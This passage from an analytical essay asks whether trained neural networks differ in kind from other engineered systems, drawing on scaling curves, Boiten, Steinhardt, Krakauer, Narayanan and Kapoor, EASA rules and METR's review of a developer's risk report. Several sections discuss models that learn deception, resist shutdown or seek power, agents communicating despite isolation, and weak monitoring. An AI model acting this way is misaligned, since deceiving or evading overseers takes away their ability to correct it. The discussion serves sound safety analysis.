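If a researcher gives credit only for a perfect answer, the model seems to have almost no ability until it gets most digits right, and then its score rises rapidly, whereas counting correct digits shows steady progress throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the supposedly sudden abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. The jumps they examined largely disappeared with smoother scores. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing harsh scoring methods.

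Schaeffer and colleagues showed convincingly that a jump in a score does not prove a jump inside the model. But often only a perfect answer will do. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found tasks on which models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scores, so scoring does not account for every case. And to use Schaeffer's point for forecasting, someone has to know which smaller measurement to track before the ability appears. For a ten-digit sum, the obvious choice is accuracy on each digit, but there is no agreed equivalent for finding a new proof in mathematics.

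In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models on its internal code. The figures clearly show the gap between loss and ability. The third column below converts each loss *L* to a typical probability for the correct token, e⁻ᴸ, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What it could newly do |
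|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Make good use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |

The typical probability rises by only ten percentage points from the first row to the last. OpenAI wrote that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. It expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's stronger claim that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

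Models with the same loss can also have very different abilities. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from later stages of training that loss does not measure, including the training that teaches models to reason at length before answering.

### The faster fall in error

Even the smooth curve has changed. OpenAI reports that its models' loss began falling much faster in 2026, an improvement that thezvi dates from GPT-5.3. The formula above would suggest a slowdown if developers had only kept doubling their computing power at regular intervals, because each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

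This is consistent with the formula, because a scaling curve describes what happens when developers apply one method with more computing power, and a better method can start a new curve. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. Developers can use the curve to predict what a larger version of a known design will achieve, but not when someone will find a better design.

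Some of the acceleration might be measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and thezvi, who doubts it, notes that OpenAI admits to having used little test text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the acceleration. But it could not by itself explain a steep fall in 2026 among models that divide text in the same way.

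Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The report appeared in April, before OpenAI published its loss figures, so forecasters who had extended a straight line through the earlier results were already too cautious by then.

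OpenAI proposes using loss as a warning sign. Developers would agree on a level, judged by loss and other measurements, and would not go beyond it until they could understand and monitor their models better. Loss is useful for this because developers can estimate it before training a model. But the level is hard to choose, because nobody knows which abilities will appear just beyond it, and because further training can add abilities to a model whose loss is already below the limit of what developers have tested.

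## The arguments for a difference in kind and for a difference in degree

Nobody predicted which abilities language models would gain as their error fell, but nobody predicted the dive of Qantas flight 72 or the path of the Iberian blackout either. Surprise alone therefore does not put AI in a class of its own. Several writers think that the origin of neural networks, or the way their parts interact, does. None of them sets out the whole case in one place, but together their arguments amount to this:

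1. Engineers make large systems dependable by dividing them into parts that they can specify, test and repair separately.
2. Training a neural network does not produce such parts.
3. The usual methods therefore cannot make a trained network dependable, however much effort engineers put in.
4. Every other engineered system has such parts at some level of description.
5. Trained networks therefore differ from other engineered systems in kind.

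### Systems that nobody can check in pieces

*Does current AI represent a dead end?*, by Eerke Boiten, makes this argument most directly. It was published by BCS, the British professional body for computing. Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, spent twenty years on formal methods, which use mathematics to show that programs meet their specifications. His argument relies on compositionality, meaning that engineers can understand a combined system from what its parts do and how they fit together, without looking inside the parts. Suppose one program sorts any list, and another removes duplicates from any sorted list. An engineer who has verified both can run them in that order and be sure that no duplicates remain.

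Boiten regards emergent behaviour as almost the exact opposite. A formula describes how each neuron behaves, but the formulas and the wiring do little to explain what the whole network does. Engineers can therefore only test the finished system, and Boiten gives several reasons why that is not enough.

One argument for a difference in kind is that the usual measure of how thoroughly software has been tested stops working. That measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Tests that run only 60 per cent of the lines have clearly missed something. In a neural network, Boiten says, the entire system takes part in every computation, so the first test would reach full coverage and further tests could not increase it.

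Many AI systems also choose their outputs partly at random, so a correct answer shows only that the system can give one. A model that answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 trials without an error. When developers retrain a model to correct an error, the change is not confined to one place. Boiten concludes that professionals should not use current AI in any serious application.

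Boiten's claim that networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do is too strong. Researchers have since found groups of neurons that serve language more than reasoning, and pieces of weights that are active on only some inputs. Testers could in principle record which of these pieces their tests have exercised. Boiten also goes too far in saying that regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change, is impossible. Developers can rerun old tests on a retrained model, but they have no way to work out which other behaviours the change could have affected.

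The argument is therefore a good account of what engineers cannot do at present, but it does not show that they will never be able to do it. Boiten would welcome compositional neural networks, and already accepts current ones in limited roles within larger systems, where something else can reliably detect their errors.

### Systems that people grow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe AI systems as grown, not crafted, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the book's online supplements, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, compares these systems with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, because they would not have included a number without a purpose, but nobody can do this for a language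 model.

People who disagree about the dangers mostly accept this description. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that generative AI is opaque in a way that "fundamentally differs from traditional software". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares developing language models to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opacity. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate later acknowledged it was untrue.

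Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can read every number in a network, but think the numbers are the wrong level of description. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants an explanation of the gears, because a description of the atoms would be true but wouldn't help them.

They also describe being impressed by a repair to Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that had said 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found strong activity at positions in the network that they had linked to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded, but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The repair also fixed only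 one answer, and permanently suppressing those positions would presumably make the model worse at questions about dates.

The evolved circuit shows that an unusual origin does not make a difference in kind. The argument from growth works only if it explains why nobody knows what the parts do, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat that ignorance as something research could reduce. They guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, and have urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. Even a gap that large is a difference of degree, unless the understanding needed keeps growing as models become more capable, which they fear.

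### Parts that adapt to one another

Jacob Steinhardt reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing neural networks with complex adaptive systems such as cities, markets and ecosystems, whose many components adapt to their environment and to one another. When a city widens a road to relieve congestion, for example, the extra space attracts more drivers. The weights in a neural network also adapt to one another, since training adjusts each one to suit the current values of the rest.

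Steinhardt argued that three standard engineering methods fail in such systems:

- Reliability: a government can test its messages on many audiences before a campaign, but people who dislike the campaign may form a new opposition to it.
- Modularity: the US constitution separates the branches of government, but over two centuries each branch has found ways to extend its power. Repeated tuning can similarly erode the modularity of a climate model.
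- Redundancy: when several parts do the same job, changing one achieves little. Closing a street may just move its traffic to the next one, and networks also learn spare copies of a function.

An obvious objection is that neurons, unlike drivers or politicians, have no aims and do not adapt once training ends. Steinhardt's first answer was that groups of neurons might acquire aims and protect themselves even though single neurons cannot. He compared this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person may invent reasons to keep a compulsion and resist attempts to remove it, although no single brain cell wants anything. His second answer was that even a fixed model belongs to a larger system of users, other programs and the internet, which does adapt. People search for prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and if a model's writing style becomes popular, text in that style may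 enter the training data for the next model.

The answer about groups of neurons is still speculative. The best candidate for self-protection in a network was the compensation researchers saw after they disabled a part of it. In the models where they examined this compensation most closely, fixed rules explained most of it.

Feedback from outside the model is easier to document. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. But other technology has outside feedback too. The programs behind the Amazon outage reacted to one another's delays, and customers who retry a failed request are part of the feedback loop. Outside feedback therefore supports the claim that AI in use is hard to control, but not the claim that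 it differs in kind from other technology.

### Engineering without the classical assumptions

In *Emergent Engineering* (2019), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguished designed machines from systems that adapt. He listed five assumptions of classical engineering and argued that economies, immune systems and ecosystems violate nearly all of them. The last column below extends the comparison to neural networks, which Krakauer was not writing about.

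| Classical assumption | Systems that adapt | A trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Known principles cover the parts and the whole | Few principles for either | Exact rules for each neuron, but few for the whole |
| Parts are almost free of faults | Parts often fail, and the system relies on averages | Neurons compute the same result each time, apart from rare hardware faults |
| Designers remove uncertainty and restrict what parts can do | Parts have large, poorly understood repertoires | Training is free to set millions or billions of weights |
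| The system operates where its response is roughly linear | It often operates near thresholds | Its response is non-linear |
| Parts do not adapt | Parts adapt continually | Weights adapt in training, then normally stay fixed |

A trained network has the dependable parts of a machine and the unplanned organisation of something that evolved, so it matches neither of the first two columns. Thompson's circuit is an intermediate case because a search also organised it, but the behaviour of its parts changed with the temperature.

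Krakauer thought people could still engineer such systems. A vaccine works because the immune system adapts to it, and contributes very little immunity directly. An auction sets a price without anyone working out what the goods are worth. In both cases, engineers choose the conditions under which a system adapts and accept a range of outcomes. Training a network is similar. Krakauer acknowledged that this approach means giving up on ideals such as total security. That may be reasonable for an auction, but it is a poor fit for a function that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours.

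Steinhardt gave similar advice. He advised developers against starting training with assessors who are easy to fool and gradually improving them, since a model might learn slightly better deception at each stage. He compared this to treating an infection, where doctors give enough antibiotic to kill all the bacteria because a low dose leaves survivors that can evolve resistance. He also suggested using a variety of models so that some could check others. But like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, these models may share mistakes, because AI developers often train them on much of the same text.

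### Why the difference may be one of degree

The opposing argument, for a difference in degree, starts from the observation that unforeseen interactions remain in every large system. Airliners, memory chips and cloud services all had them after years of careful work. Their engineers achieved good safety records by limiting the damage, watching for trouble and repairing what they found, not by removing every such interaction. If people can do the same for AI, neural networks differ from these systems only in degree.

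Supporters of this view object that the word "complex" can make an argument circular. If people call a system complex because they cannot predict or control it, then "complex systems are hard to control" is true by definition and explains nothing. Perrow's ratings of industries had a similar weakness. Steinhardt's definition partly avoids this problem, because whether parts adapt to one another is a fact about the system and not about its observers. But he also relied on emergence, which he described as behaviour at one scale that people cannot easily reduce to behaviour at a smaller one, and what counts as easy depends on the observer. Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring structure first and difficulty separately, as the study of oil refineries did with complexity and fires.

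Another objection is that most of Steinhardt's examples stop after one attempt. A city that widens a road and gets more traffic has learned something, and can try a toll next. Anthropic's work on fictional dilemmas similarly moved from training that achieved little to training that worked far better. Separating the branches of government may still have been useful even though they have extended their powers. Judging whether it was would require a comparison with a government that had no separation.

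Learning by repeated attempts, though, requires people to notice each failure and survive it. The dilemmas give less reassurance that people will notice failures, because training on cases like those in a test can hide a problem from people who rely on that test.

#### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the fullest case for treating AI like earlier inventions. They argue that control can come from outside the network, and do not claim that networks divide neatly into parts. In their view, discussion has concentrated too much on two extremes: leaving safety to the model, or having a person approve every action. Engineers in other fields already use methods that fall between these. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, access rules give a program only the permissions its task requires, and reversible actions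 let people undo mistakes. Auditors can examine a system before its release, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the point with phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model that helps to write a persuasive email has no access to the information that would distinguish a thief from a marketer, because that information exists only in the criminal's other programs. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. In the terms of modular design, Narayanan and Kapoor put the safeguards at the interfaces and leave the inside of the model obscure.

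The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects to inferring that AI is normal from the gradual arrival of its effects. That objection seems right, because the speed at which businesses adopt a technology is weak evidence of how its parts interact, and a slowly spreading system could still fail all three tests of modularity. But slow adoption would still matter for safety, because it gives people time to learn from failures while they are small.

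#### Weights that anyone with access can read

Neural networks have an advantage over most large systems in that their computations can be repeated exactly. Researchers who keep a model's weights, the input and the settings for any random choices can change one number, rerun the computation, and attribute every difference in the result to that change. Investigators of the Iberian blackout had incomplete records and could not rerun the events of 28 April. Narayanan and Kapoor list the ability to examine a system's internals among the advantages of people trying to detect deception, but add that its value depends on how the system is designed and on investment in the research.

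Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from researchers' perfect access to networks. They think neuroscientists understand brains better than AI researchers understand networks, even though neuroscientists cannot read every neuron in a living brain. They suggest that the problem must be hard if perfect access has produced so little understanding. But they also estimate that in early 2025 research into understanding networks had about 0.1 per cent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much money. Slow progress by so few people is weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve.

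The advantage is also limited in practice. People outside a company usually cannot see its best models' weights. When a model uses the internet or works alongside other agents, investigators can repeat its calculations only if someone recorded everything it received, and they cannot restore the outside world to its earlier state.

### How aviation regulators treat learned components

Regulators' rules offer some practical evidence on whether the difference is one of kind or degree. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing guidance on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Its March 2024 concept paper divides an AI-based system into ordinary subsystems and at least one that contains a learned model. Inside that subsystem, ordinary hardware and software prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. Existing guidance still applies to everything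 except the model.

For the model, EASA says existing development assurance methods "are not adapted" to learning. A 2026 paper on certification, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, says this is because development now starts from data, whereas standards such as DO-178 assume it starts from requirements. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it would expect.

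| Subject | Ordinary software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security of the whole system | Formal assessments | The same assessments, with extra guidance for AI |
| Intended function | Written requirements | Written requirements, plus the limits of the conditions in which the model may operate |
| Link from requirements to the product | Tracing each requirement to code | Evidence that developers selected, labelled and checked suitable data |
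| Verification | Reviews and tests of the code | Tests on unfamiliar data and of robustness to disturbances |
| After entry into service | Fault reporting and control of changes | The same, plus monitoring for worse performance and changes in the data |

EASA also plans for the possibility that this evidence will fall short. In its concept paper, it accepts that people may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and that designers may then have to deal with the remaining risk by other means. Critics have objected that developers can verify some of the process's objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

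Aviation software has an assurance level, the highest being A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA said it would at first reject learned components that include anything at level A or B. For models that learn from data without labelled answers, it would accept only level D. By this standard, a learned component could help a crew spot another aircraft but could not replace the A330's stall protection.

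These are still proposals. EASA published the first formal one, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. By September 2026, the public comment period had closed but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that act with little or no human supervision. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves aviation to these specialised rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Act's obligations for AI used as a safety component now start in August 2028.

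The proposed rules fit both sides of the argument, at different levels. At the level of the aircraft, a learned model is one more part with specified inputs and outputs, and regulators can handle it much as they handle any component they do not fully trust. Inside the model, regulators no longer ask for the kind of evidence they demand from all other software. This may not be permanent, since EASA intends to revisit the limits once it has more experience. The approach also depends on giving the model a narrow job. The designers of a stall warning can list everything it may send to the rest of the aircraft, whereas the interface of a language model that writes and runs its own programs permits almost anything a computer can do.

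### What the assurance of current models rests on

No regulator certifies general language models as EASA certifies aircraft, so the nearest equivalent is a developer's own safety case and outside reviews of it. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR assessed this argument in *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic’s Risk Report* (October 2026).

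METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

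Relying on limited capabilities for safety can be reasonable. Limits on the A330's protections also made the flaw behind Qantas 72 less dangerous, but Airbus had designed those limits and knew where they were. Nobody designs the limits on what a language model can do, and developers try hard to remove them. The assurance therefore lasts only until the models improve, and people are bad at predicting when a particular ability will appear.

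METR's findings count against the view that existing controls make AI an ordinary engineering problem. They do not show a difference in kind, because a company could monitor any product inadequately.

### From unpredictable parts to catastrophe

Thompson's circuit had a mechanism nobody could explain, and the worst it could do was confuse two tones. An argument that runs from unpredictability to disaster needs further premises:

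- The system pursues goals, and does not merely behave in unexpected ways.
- Its goals conflict with what people want.
- They give it reason to gain power or to resist being shut down.
- It has enough ability and access to do enormous damage.
- People fail to notice or stop it in time.

The chance that all five claims are true depends heavily on how likely each one is. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that those above it are true, the combined chance is 59 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of such estimates for policy because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to derive them.

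Steinhardt tried to support the premises about goals with examples from other complex systems. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest, although each ant follows simple rules. Organisations often pursue goals that differ from both their official purpose and their members' wishes, and many pursue self-preservation and growth. He thought a network might likewise learn to pursue goals, many of which would be easier to achieve with more power. In 2023 he considered resistance to change and emergent goals "not yet commonplace" in networks, but expected them to arise.

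The analogy is imperfect because training selects a model's weights for their score on a task, not for survival. Colonies and companies that failed to preserve themselves have mostly disappeared, so the survivors are bound to appear geared towards survival. Self-preservation in itself gains a model nothing in training, although a model could still learn to avoid shutdown as a means to finishing the task. Developers also keep and copy the models they like, but this form of selection favours usefulness and apparent good behaviour.

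Yudkowsky and Soares go much further than Steinhardt. According to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world, object that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The objection is fairer to some premises than to others. There is plenty of evidence that developers cannot fully predict what training will do. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another of the book's supplements, cites the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025, possibly as a side effect of an unrelated change. The incident supports the claim about prediction but is little evidence of what goals a far more capable system would have.

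Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous system would get the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important.

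This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes its instructions too literally, because such an AI would fail early and visibly. It is a weaker answer to the fear of one that behaves well in minor jobs and badly in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address with better detection and with safeguards outside the model. But a trial in a minor job is useful only if the behaviour carries over to the major one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results in the blackmail test did not carry over well. Unpredictability makes a clean record less informative about whether a system has harmful goals, even though it does not create those goals.
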